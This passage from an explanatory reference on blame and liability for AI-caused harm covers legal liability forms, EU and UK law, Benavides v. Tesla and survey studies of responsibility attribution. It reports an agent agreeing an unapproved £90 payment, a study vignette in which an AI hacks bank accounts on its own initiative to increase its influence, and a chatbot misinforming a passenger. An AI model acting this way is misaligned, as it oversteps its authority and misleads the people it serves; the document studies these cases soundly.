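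Porter and colleagues mention that philosophers also deny moral agency to AI systems on the grounds that they lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. How much each of these matters depends on what blame is. If resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, as the philosopher Gideon Rosen believes, it makes no sense to resent something that cannot suffer. On Strawson's account, an agent must be able to show good or ill will, which seems to require understanding and reasons of its own. On Scanlon's account, it must be able to take part in relationships that its conduct could damage.

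The functional case for holding AI systems responsible starts from what blame achieves. In 1930 the philosopher Moritz Schlick argued that asking who is responsible means asking whom a reward or punishment would motivate. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent without a mind can still be a source of moral good or evil, and that people can censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. If criticism makes an AI agent behave better, a functionalist can say it makes sense to hold the agent responsible.

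Wallace objects to forward-looking theories of this kind. He argues that blame is about what a particular person did, whereas a theory based on good effects has to consider anyone whom our response might influence. In extreme cases, such a theory could recommend treating an innocent person as blameworthy. Strawson's essay suggests a further objection. He contrasted resentment with an "objective" attitude, in which we see someone as a thing "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". A developer who retrains a model takes that attitude towards it almost literally.

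The two sides interpret the behaviour of current agents differently. Suppose Maria complains, and her agent apologises, explains that it misjudged the fee and asks for approval from then on. A functionalist will say that it responded as a blameworthy employee should. A critic will say that it learned to produce apologies from text people wrote, so the apology is poor evidence that it has any regard for Maria. Porter and colleagues recognise that agents built on language models can pursue complex goals over long periods, but still report a consensus that such systems lack the agency that moral responsibility requires.

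The functionalist seems right that correcting the agent is worthwhile, but that alone doesn't show that the agent deserves blame, since people also repair brakes, which deserve none. Survey participants often blame AI systems anyway, but their reactions aren't evidence that the systems deserve it. For now, an evaluator can record that Maria's agent broke a rule and contributed to the cost, and recommend changing the agent, without calling it blameworthy.

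She should then apply the five conditions to the people involved, without assuming that one of them must be to blame because the agent is not. Maria has a good excuse if the supplier assured her that the software would block any unapproved payment. If the supplier knew that this was false, the supplier deserves the blame. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

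## Liability to compensate

Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the £90 that Maria's agent agreed to pay, but somebody will be £90 worse off. The victim bears a loss unless someone else has a duty to compensate them. A court that decides who must pay may therefore have to choose between innocent people.

The Supreme Court of Minnesota faced that choice in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes whenever they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock. The judges agreed that the crew had shown good judgment, so on Duff's account they could fully answer any accusation. The court still made the shipping company pay, because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

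### Four forms of liability

Fault liability, which includes negligence, requires an obligation, a breach of it and a causal contribution to the harm. It is the form of liability closest to blame, but a person can be liable without being to blame, as when a learner driver has to pay compensation although she did her best.

Strict liability does not require a breach of duty. Davis defines it as liability where there is causal agency but no fault. A quarry firm that takes every precaution when it blasts rock must still pay if a stone goes through someone's roof. The victim has to show that the defendant contributed to the harm and had a particular connection to the danger, such as doing the blasting, keeping a tiger or making a defective product.

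Under vicarious liability, one party must pay for harm caused by another's fault. If a van driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the driver's employer must compensate the cyclist, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well. The cyclist need not show that the employer contributed to the accident. However, the employer is liable only if the driver worked under its authority and the accident was closely connected with the work it gave him.

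Surety liability requires only a contract and someone else's failure to pay. A father who guarantees his daughter's rent owes it if she stops paying, even if he did not cause her to stop and has no authority over her.

| Form | What makes the payer liable | What the payer may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Obligation, breach, causal contribution | Blameworthiness |
| Strict | Causal contribution, connection with the danger | Breach, blameworthiness |
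| Vicarious | Authority over someone who did wrong in the course of a task | Breach, causal contribution, blameworthiness |
| Surety | A promise to pay | All of these, and authority |

The last three forms show that liability without fault is coherent. Davis treats whether the law *should* impose it as a matter for moral argument.

### Reasons for making someone pay

The oldest reason is corrective justice, which goes back to Aristotle. Someone who wrongfully causes a loss upsets the balance between himself and the victim, and compensation restores it. This explains why a particular defendant should pay a particular victim, but it seems to require a wrong. To extend the idea to strict liability, the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed in 1972 that people should pay for the harm they cause when they impose a much greater risk on others than others impose on them. Two motorists expose each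 other to roughly equal danger, so each should pay only for harm caused by carelessness. A pilot who flies over a farmhouse endangers the farmer, who poses no similar danger to him, so the pilot should pay for any resulting harm even if he was careful.

Deterrence is a different reason for strict liability. Suppose that each of a firm's delivery robots does €300 of harm to pedestrians a year, and that a sensor costing €100 a year would halve it. Under fault liability, a court would consider it careless to leave the sensor out, so the firm fits it and owes nothing for the remaining €150 of harm. If each robot then makes a profit of €120, the firm will run as many as it can, although each does more harm than it earns. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the €150, lose €30 on each robot and withdraw them. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that both rules encourage a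 firm to take care, but only strict liability gives it a reason to consider how much of a dangerous activity to carry on.

Liability can also spread losses. An injury that costs €2 million would ruin most people, but a firm that sells a million robots can cover it by adding €2 to the price of each. This is a reason to pay the victim out of a large pool, which need not belong to whoever caused the harm. Since 1974, New Zealand has run a public scheme that pays accident victims from levies and taxes regardless of fault, and bars most lawsuits over personal injury.

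Finally, it seems unfair for a firm to keep the profits of a risky activity while strangers bear the injuries. This supports vicarious liability, because the employer gains from the van driver's work, and the court reasoned similarly about the dock. It gives less support for making someone pay when they earn no profit, such as a volunteer who publishes free software.

The four reasons can support making different parties pay. If a distracted driver crashes a car with a driver-assistance system, corrective justice points first to the driver, while loss spreading points to the manufacturer, which can spread the loss across millions of customers. Legislatures have to decide how much weight to give each reason, and they have decided differently.

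### Electronic persons

An AI system cannot at present owe compensation. A debtor needs legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. As *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* notes, no legal system gives this status to AI systems, though companies and other institutions have it. An AI system therefore has no assets of its own. Davis mentions that in 1595 a court in Leiden tried a dog called Provetie and had it hanged for nipping a child, who died when the wound became infected. So a legal system can punish something that is not a person, but the child's parents could not have obtained compensation from the dog.

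In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Vicarious liability is also hard to apply to AI systems because they lack legal personality. It makes an employer liable when an employee commits a legal wrong, and a program cannot commit one. Someone harmed by an AI agent must therefore show that a person or company was at fault, or find a rule of strict liability that covers the case.

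In a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution also suggested other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The proposal did not depend on robots having minds, just as companies are legal persons without minds of their own. An electronic person backed by a fund would give victims one clear defendant, so they would not have to find out which programmer or supplier had made the mistake.

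More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They thought it overrated what robots could do and had no good legal model. They argued that treating a robot like a human being would imply giving it human rights, and that treating it like a company would require people behind it to direct it.

A more practical objection is that electronic personality could protect manufacturers. Suppose a manufacturer puts €50,000 into a robot's fund and the robot does €2 million of harm. If only the robot is liable, the victim is left with €1.95 million in uncompensated losses, and the manufacturer has little reason to build a safer robot. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability in this way. The law could require a larger fund or keep the manufacturer liable for the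 rest. But the compensation would then come from the fund and the manufacturer, and compulsory insurance would achieve the same result without a new kind of legal person.

That argument seems decisive for now, and the European institutions later accepted something like it. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that devices did not need legal personality, because existing persons could bear liability for the harm devices cause. In October 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution rejecting legal personality for AI systems.

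### Current law on harm from AI systems

The European Union instead extended manufacturers' liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

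The revised directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control.

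If an AI system's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the harm, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the victim shows that they are likely. It must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to produce evidence that the court ordered. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a loan applicant whom a bank's program wrongly refused. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because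 it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. The loan applicant must therefore rely mainly on national law and on rules about discrimination and data protection.

California took a narrower step with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not impose strict liability. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In terms of the eight notions, the law prevents a defendant from treating a program's causal contribution as a substitute for its own.

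The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with cars that can legally drive themselves. It became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The Act divides what a human driver used to do among three roles:

- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must see to it that the car drives safely and legally.
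- The user-in-charge is a person in the car who can take over. While the car is driving itself, she has immunity from prosecution for how it drives, which protects her from blame for what she could not control. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car properly asks her to.
- A licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the car has to be ready to drive.

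Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate anyone an insured car injures while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore does not have to wait while the manufacturer and the software supplier argue over who is to blame. Under British law, the car does the driving, a company must make it safe, and an insurer has the first duty to pay.

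### Benavides v. Tesla

The car in *Benavides v. Tesla* was not self-driving in that sense. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 miles per hour. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but gave no warning and did not brake. It hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

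McGee accepted that noticing a stop sign had been his job, not the car's. But Tesla let drivers use Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, on roads like this one, although its manual said the function was only for highways and limited-access roads. The system had also locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. After a lockout, he often just stopped, put the car in park and started again. Tesla had recorded this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

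According to the law firm WSHB, the judge dismissed two of the claims before trial, leaving those for defective design and failure to warn. The design claim came under strict liability, but an injury alone does not make a design defective. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes Florida's two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. The victims proposed design changes that would block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, use a camera to check that drivers were watching, and brake automatically for hazards outside the lane. Applying the second test is close to judging whether Tesla designed the car carefully enough, so "strict" liability for design still depends a good deal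 on fault.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the loss to Benavides Leon's parents as $59 million, and Tesla (2025) gives Angulo's as $70 million in a motion.

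| Part of the verdict | Amount | Does Tesla owe it? | Notion it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $59m + $70m = $129m | Only in part | The harm done, whoever caused it |
| McGee's share | 67% × $129m = $86.4m | No | His fault |
| Tesla's share | 33% × $129m = $42.6m | Yes | Liability, in proportion to fault |
| Punitive damages | $200m | Yes | Blameworthiness |

Tesla owes about $243 million, most of which is not compensation. The victims cannot recover McGee's share from Tesla, because under *Fla. Stat. 768.81* each party pays only for its own percentage of fault. According to a note published by the Florida Senate, the legislature extended this rule to product cases because it thought the alternative unfair to defendants that were only partly at fault. Under the revised European directive, by contrast, a manufacturer's liability to an innocent victim does not shrink because a third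 party was also at fault, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that party. That rule would make Tesla liable for all $129 million in compensation in the same case, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The 67–33 split reflects more than causal contribution. On the victims' account, either a watchful driver or a safer design would have prevented the crash, so both failures were necessary for it and Shapley shares would divide the loss equally. The jury presumably thought that McGee had behaved worse. Tesla disputes the victims' account and says that McGee was the only cause. The victims' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, but this does not show that a car with the proposed features would also have crashed.

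This verdict is also a poor guide to what an injured Tesla driver could expect to recover. Marquette University Law School notes that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would have collected nothing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders with no share of the fault, so the jury had no reason to reduce their compensation.

The $200 million in punitive damages follows different rules because its purpose is to punish and deter. According to Tesla's motion, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of recklessness comparable to manslaughter. The size of the award also depends on culpability. Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The statute, as published by the Florida Senate, raises the limit to four times for some worse conduct and removes it if the defendant specifically intended to harm the victim.

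Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because punitive damages punish wrongdoing and the jury held the driver, McGee, mainly responsible. Punitive damages do punish wrongdoing, but the conclusion does not follow. The jury's percentages compare two parties' fault for one crash, and the party less at fault may still have been reckless. Tesla's choices about design and marketing affected every driver who used Autopilot, while McGee's carelessness lasted for one journey.

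It is much less clear whether those choices were reckless. Marquette University Law School connects the award with Tesla's history of crashes, its exaggeration of what Autopilot could do, and suggestions at trial that it had deleted data about the crash. Tesla replied in August 2025 that the judge had rejected the claim that it withheld data in bad faith. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned the company two months later for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. But hiding data after a crash, however blameworthy, would not show that the design was reckless.

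Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but only 1.6 times the victims' total loss, so it exceeds a threefold limit only if the limit is based on Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

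### Whether strict liability punishes the careful

A common objection to strict liability is that it treats a careful firm like a careless one, and so seems to punish the firm for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. Tesla and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce add that strict liability will make roads more dangerous, because manufacturers will leave out helpful technology for fear of jury verdicts when drivers misuse it. The Chamber also notes that a safety feature can create new risks. For example, a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit it.

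The usual reply is that compensation is a business cost, not a punishment. The quarry firm pays for a broken roof as it pays for dynamite and wages, and nobody thinks worse of it for having those costs. It can insure against such damage, and it still has a financial reason to be careful, because care reduces accidents and therefore claims. If the firm does not pay, the homeowner must, although she was at least as careful and gained nothing from the blasting.

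This answers the complaint about punishment better than the complaint about innovation. Suppose each delivery robot also keeps a van off the road, which prevents €200 of injuries to other people a year. With its €120 profit and €150 of harm, each robot now does €170 more good than harm. Under strict liability the firm still loses €30 on each robot and withdraws them, because it receives nothing for the injuries it prevents. The remedy may be to make van operators pay for the injuries they cause too. Vans would then cost more to run, so customers would be willing to pay more for robot deliveries. Where legislators cannot do this, they have a reason to limit liability for the safer technology or to compensate some victims from public funds.

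The objection is weaker against product liability, which in design cases requires a defect and so does not make a manufacturer pay for every crash. Florida also judges a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product. If Tesla is right that no car in 2019 could have prevented this crash, its complaint is that the jury misapplied a reasonably lenient rule. The objection applies fully to punitive damages, because they are a punishment. A firm that was merely unlucky, or even ordinarily careless, should not have to pay them.

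## Whether people separate the notions in practice

The jury in the Tesla case had to express its view of a driver and a carmaker as two percentages. Researchers can instead ask the same people about each notion separately, and the answers should show whether people who have never read Hart or Davis make similar distinctions.

### The bail surveys

Lima and colleagues did this in their two surveys about bail. They recruited US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the answers of those who passed the attention checks, 200 people in the first survey and 194 in the second. Everyone read that a court in Broward County, Florida, was starting to use an AI program. In the first survey, the program and a human adviser took turns advising early-career judges. In the second, the program and human judges took turns making the decisions.

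Each person read eight short cases about real defendants whom COMPAS had scored. The cases covered every combination of a human or an AI agent, bail granted or refused, and a defendant who did or did not commit another crime within two years. In the first survey, the judge always followed the advice. After each case, people rated how much they agreed with statements on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Some people saw statements about preventing further offences, as in the table below, and others saw matching statements about protecting the defendant's rights. Lima and colleagues had first tested the survey on six people, asked them to paraphrase the statements, and reworded some to bring people's understanding closer to the intended definitions.

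The two columns on the right show how much higher people rated human agents than AI agents, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Notion | Statement about the agent | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "has the authority to prevent further offenses" | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Skill | "has the skills needed to prevent further offenses" | 0.65* | 0.80* |
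| Task | It is the agent's "task to prevent further offenses" | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Obligation | "should ensure that no further offense is committed" | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Answerability | "should justify their advice/decision" | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Causal contribution | The agent's decision "led to" the reoffence or its prevention | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Praise | "should be praised" for preventing the reoffence | 0.13 | 0.46* |
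| Blame | "should be blamed" for failing to prevent the reoffence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Liability | "should compensate those harmed by the reoffense" | 0.12 | −0.05 |

People agreed most strongly that the agent should justify the advice or decision. Obligation, task, authority and skill came next. Ratings of causal contribution and praise were close to neutral, and those of blame and liability were lowest.

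The answers formed two clusters. People who rated an agent highly on task, authority, skill or obligation tended to rate it highly on the other three. Ratings of causal contribution, blame, praise and liability also rose and fell together, while answerability belonged to neither cluster.

These clusters roughly match the distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking notions. The differences between humans and AI suggest that people have more than the two or three notions of responsibility that the clusters might imply. Two ratings can vary together without measuring the same thing, just as height and weight do. Human decision-makers scored 0.89 points higher than the program on authority but only 0.21 points higher on obligation, although both notions are in the same cluster. People thought that the program ought to ensure a good result almost as much as a judge ought to, but they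 doubted much more that it had the authority or skill to do so. They also gave human decision-makers more praise than the program but about the same amount of blame.

The design of the surveys may have helped produce the clusters. A judge has the same task and authority whether she grants bail or refuses it, so people had little reason to change those ratings between cases. Causal contribution and blame depend on what happened in the case. Granting bail instead of refusing it raised both ratings by about a point, but raised the ratings for task and skill by only about a tenth of a point. Ratings that depend on the details of a case will tend to correlate, even if people distinguish all the notions behind them.

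Answerability plausibly differs from the other notions of responsibility because people can want reasons from someone they do not blame, as in Duff's example of the damaged car. But some respondents may have taken "should justify" to mean only that the program should display its reasoning, which is a requirement for its designers.

### What the surveys leave uncertain

Each notion had only one statement, and its wording mattered a lot. People agreed more with statements about protecting rights than with statements about preventing offences. For decision-makers, this difference in wording affected all four forward-looking ratings more than whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI. On obligation, the wording made a difference of 0.99 points, compared with 0.21 for the type of decision-maker. Lima and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about control, because a judge can directly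 protect a defendant's rights but cannot supervise him after release. Several differently worded statements for each notion would have made it easier to separate people's views about the notion from their reactions to a particular phrase.

Lima and colleagues conclude that people assign similar levels of causal responsibility, blame and liability to humans and AI, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the ratings are equal. Among advisers, a difference of 0.17 points on answerability was significant, while a difference of 0.12 on liability was not. The liability statement appeared in only some cases, which makes a small difference harder to detect. To show that ratings are equal, researchers would have to decide how small a difference is negligible and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Equality seems plausible for the blame of decision-makers, where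 the estimated difference is only 0.03, but the survey does not establish it.

The result for liability is also hard to interpret because a program has no money, and two ratings can be equally low for different reasons. Someone who disagrees that the program should compensate the victims may think that nobody owes them anything, that the state should pay, or that a program cannot pay. Only the last reason is specific to AI. Judges may have received low ratings because people do not expect compensation in such cases. Lima and colleagues note that at least 21 American states did not compensate people for years of wrongful imprisonment.

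The respondents were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and almost 60% called themselves liberal, compared with about a third of the population. Lima and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their results conflict with earlier studies of self-driving cars and medical systems, so the findings may not apply outside bail decisions.

### Who chose to hack the bank

The bail surveys compared a human and an AI doing the same job in different cases. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, put both into one incident. In their story, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They varied how much of the plan was his:

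- Brown tells the system to make money quickly by infiltrating accounts at the bank, so he chooses both the goal and the means.
- Brown says only "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack the bank.
- Brown mentions that he wants money for a political campaign. The system infers that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank on its own initiative.

Between 52 and 56 people read each version. They rated the AI and Brown separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution, so a lower number in the last column means the agent made more difference.

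| Who chose what | Cause: AI, Brown | Blame: AI, Brown | Likelihood without: AI, Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the means | 62, 82 | 47, 87 | 22, 24 |
| Brown chose the goal, the AI the means | 80, 51 | 74, 50 | 19, 41 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 78, 48 | 73, 49 | 29, 48 |

The top row shows that people distinguished between the but-for test, causation and blame. On the but-for test, they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without Brown as without the AI. Yet they rated Brown 20 points higher than the AI as a cause and 39 points higher on blame. They evidently thought that the AI could contribute a great deal to a crime without deserving much blame for it.

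Ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado think the first change reflects perceived autonomy. An AI looks like someone else's tool when it carries out an explicit order, but not when it decides to hack a bank. Björnsson and Persson's explanation hypothesis predicts something similar, because the motives of whoever chose the crime are the main explanation for it.

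In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. When the AI told him to infiltrate the accounts, people rated Brown's blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. He therefore received more blame than the AI whether he gave the criminal order or obeyed it. When the AI said only "generate money quickly" and Brown chose to hack, they rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. People seem to have assumed that a human can refuse an instruction more easily than an AI can.

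A further experiment added the system's developer. In one version, Brown again ordered the hack, but the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks and had released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. People thought the developer could foresee the harm better than Brown could (81 versus 71), but they blamed Brown more (88 versus 78).

The same people put the likelihood of the losses at 59 without Brown and at 24 without the AI, but still rated Brown as much more of a cause (86 against 54). Perhaps they assumed that somebody else would soon have made the same request of such a dangerous system, much as Davis imagines someone else replacing the lifeguard. Whatever the explanation, people who answer like this do not use "cause" to mean the person without whom the harm would not have happened.

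Causal ratings also depended on how many other agents appeared in the story. When Brown had asked only for money, his causal rating was 51. In a version that described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, his rating fell to 25. Brown's actions were the same in both versions, and nobody had told participants to divide a fixed total between the agents. An investigator who lists every component of an AI system in a report may therefore unintentionally make its user look less important. However, all these experiments used variations on one fictional crime, and all the participants lived in Britain or the United States.

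### Hearing "cause" as "culprit"

People may have rated Brown highly as a cause because they took the question to be about blame. Samland and Waldmann (2016) argue that people can understand a question about whether someone is a cause in two ways, as asking how much that person contributed to the outcome or whether that person is morally accountable for it.

In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a university receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, although each took one pen.

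Normality could explain this without supposing that people misunderstood the question. The ordinary notion of a cause may favour abnormal events, and a professor taking a pen is less normal than an assistant taking one. Halpern's definition also uses normality to choose between possible causes. But Samland and Waldmann argue that causal judgments also depend on whether the person acted intentionally and knew about the norm. If the professor had never heard of the rule about pens, his act would be just as unusual, so normality alone would give us no reason to call him less of a cause. His ignorance would, however, give us a reason to hold him less accountable. Their five experiments favour this account over two alternatives.

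*Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* supports the same conclusion using a different method. Its participants learned what caused what from a series of separate trials, which drew their attention to the mechanism. Norms then no longer influenced their causal judgments. The trials may merely have distracted people from the norms, but the result suggests that people can judge causal contribution separately when the task makes clear that they are being asked about it.

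The ambiguity creates a problem for one interpretation of the bail surveys. Lima and colleagues explain the similar blame for humans and AI with the path model, in which people ask who caused a harm before they assign blame. On this explanation, respondents blamed the two similarly because they thought the two had contributed similarly to the harm. But if some respondents took the statement about causation as another way of asking about blame, the similar causal ratings can't explain the similar blame, because they partly measure blame themselves. The statement's wording, "led to", sounds less like an accusation than "caused", so the problem may be small, but the survey cannot rule it out.

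An evaluator who interviews witnesses can avoid some of this trouble by not using the word "cause". She can ask what would have happened if the nurse had not given the second dose. She should also specify what the witness should imagine happening instead, because "if Brown had not asked" could mean that nobody asked or that the next user did.

### Sharing responsibility with a teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report four experiments with 1,801 people. In each, a two-member team at a bank assesses loan applications. One member is human and the other is either an AI system or a second human. An audit finds that the team made a mistake but does not reveal which member made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members using a slider from 0 to 100. The table shows the share they gave to the first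 human, who was either an employee in the story or the participant.

| Experiment | Mistake | Whose share | With an AI | With a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory lending | Their own | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | An employee's | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Loans that clients could not repay | Their own | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
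| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Their own | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, the human received a larger share of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. This is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and an AI system that cannot object would seem easy to blame. The result was much the same for minor harm (wrong file numbers) as for serious harm (falsified information).

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In the second experiment, people thought the employee had more freedom than the AI to decide how to do the work, and this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect. In the fourth experiment, people also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

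The result does not always mean that people considered the human more responsible than the AI. In the first experiment, they accepted more responsibility than they would have with a human colleague, but they still gave themselves 48 points out of 100 and the AI 52.

It is also unclear which notion of responsibility they were dividing. The first experiment asked only which party was more responsible for the outcome. The second and third averaged the answers to three questions, which in this report's terms concern causal contribution (on whom the outcome mainly depended), responsibility in an unspecified sense (who was most responsible), and a sanction (who should take most of the punishment). The answers were closely related, which might mean that people do not separate these notions when they judge a team.

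The slider could also have produced this pattern, because any share that the AI does not receive has to go to the human. Someone who thinks punishing a program is pointless has to move the slider towards the employee, even if she doubts that he did anything wrong. Punishment cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the effect also appeared in the first experiment, which did not ask about punishment. The effect was 7 points there and 10 points in the fourth experiment, which told the same story but used three questions. Punishment may have enlarged the effect, but the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

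### Why the studies disagree

These studies contradict one another if they are treated as tests of whether people hold humans or AI more responsible. The bail surveys found similar blame for both. In the story about the bank hack, people blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose the means, and less when it did not. In the loan teams, people shifted responsibility towards the human. Carro and Lagnado list further conflicts in earlier work. People blamed self-driving systems more than their human drivers, but blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same agricultural decision. In a healthcare setting, they judged humans and AI about equally.

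Some of this disagreement probably comes from studies measuring different notions. In the bail surveys, the same people judged the same cases, and the difference between human and AI decision-makers ranged from 0.89 points on authority to almost nothing on blame. A researcher who asked only who was "responsible" could have found a large difference or none, depending on which sense the respondents had in mind.

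The loan experiments may be an example. They measured autonomy by asking who had more say in managing the work and who had more opportunity to decide without consulting anyone, which is close to what this reference calls authority. People may have given the human more responsibility partly because they assumed that an employee is in charge of the software he works with. On that interpretation, the finding agrees with the bail surveys, in which humans also scored higher on authority.

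Measuring different notions cannot explain every difference between studies' results, though. Carro and Lagnado asked about blame in every version of their story, and the AI's blame rating rose from 47 to 74 when it chose the crime itself. A study about a car that chooses its own manoeuvres and a study about a robot that follows orders could therefore reach different results even if both measured blame perfectly.

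The studies also make different comparisons:

| Study | Comparison | How people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | A human and an AI in the same role, in different cases | A separate rating for each notion |
| Carro and Lagnado | A user and an AI, usually in different roles, in one incident | A separate rating for each agent |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human with an AI teammate and a human with a human teammate | One total to divide between two agents |

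Two of these results can look contradictory but both be true, because an employee may deserve less blame than the AI he works with and still deserve more than if he had worked with a human colleague. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the notions, researchers would need to keep the incident and the roles the same, ask about each notion separately, and let people give both agents high ratings. They could then vary who chose the harmful act and see which ratings change.

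### Language models as judges

Developers already use language models to decide which AI agent in a team made a mistake, so it also matters whether these models can separate notions of responsibility. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models on 7,639 questions, in English and Chinese, about stories that end badly. Some of the stories adapt scenarios from psychological research, and others come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each story, the models answer separate questions about how far a person should be held responsible and how far they should be blamed, choosing from "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

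The model has to judge three people in one story. A general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader does and chooses that building anyway. A soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order, and the strike injures the workers.

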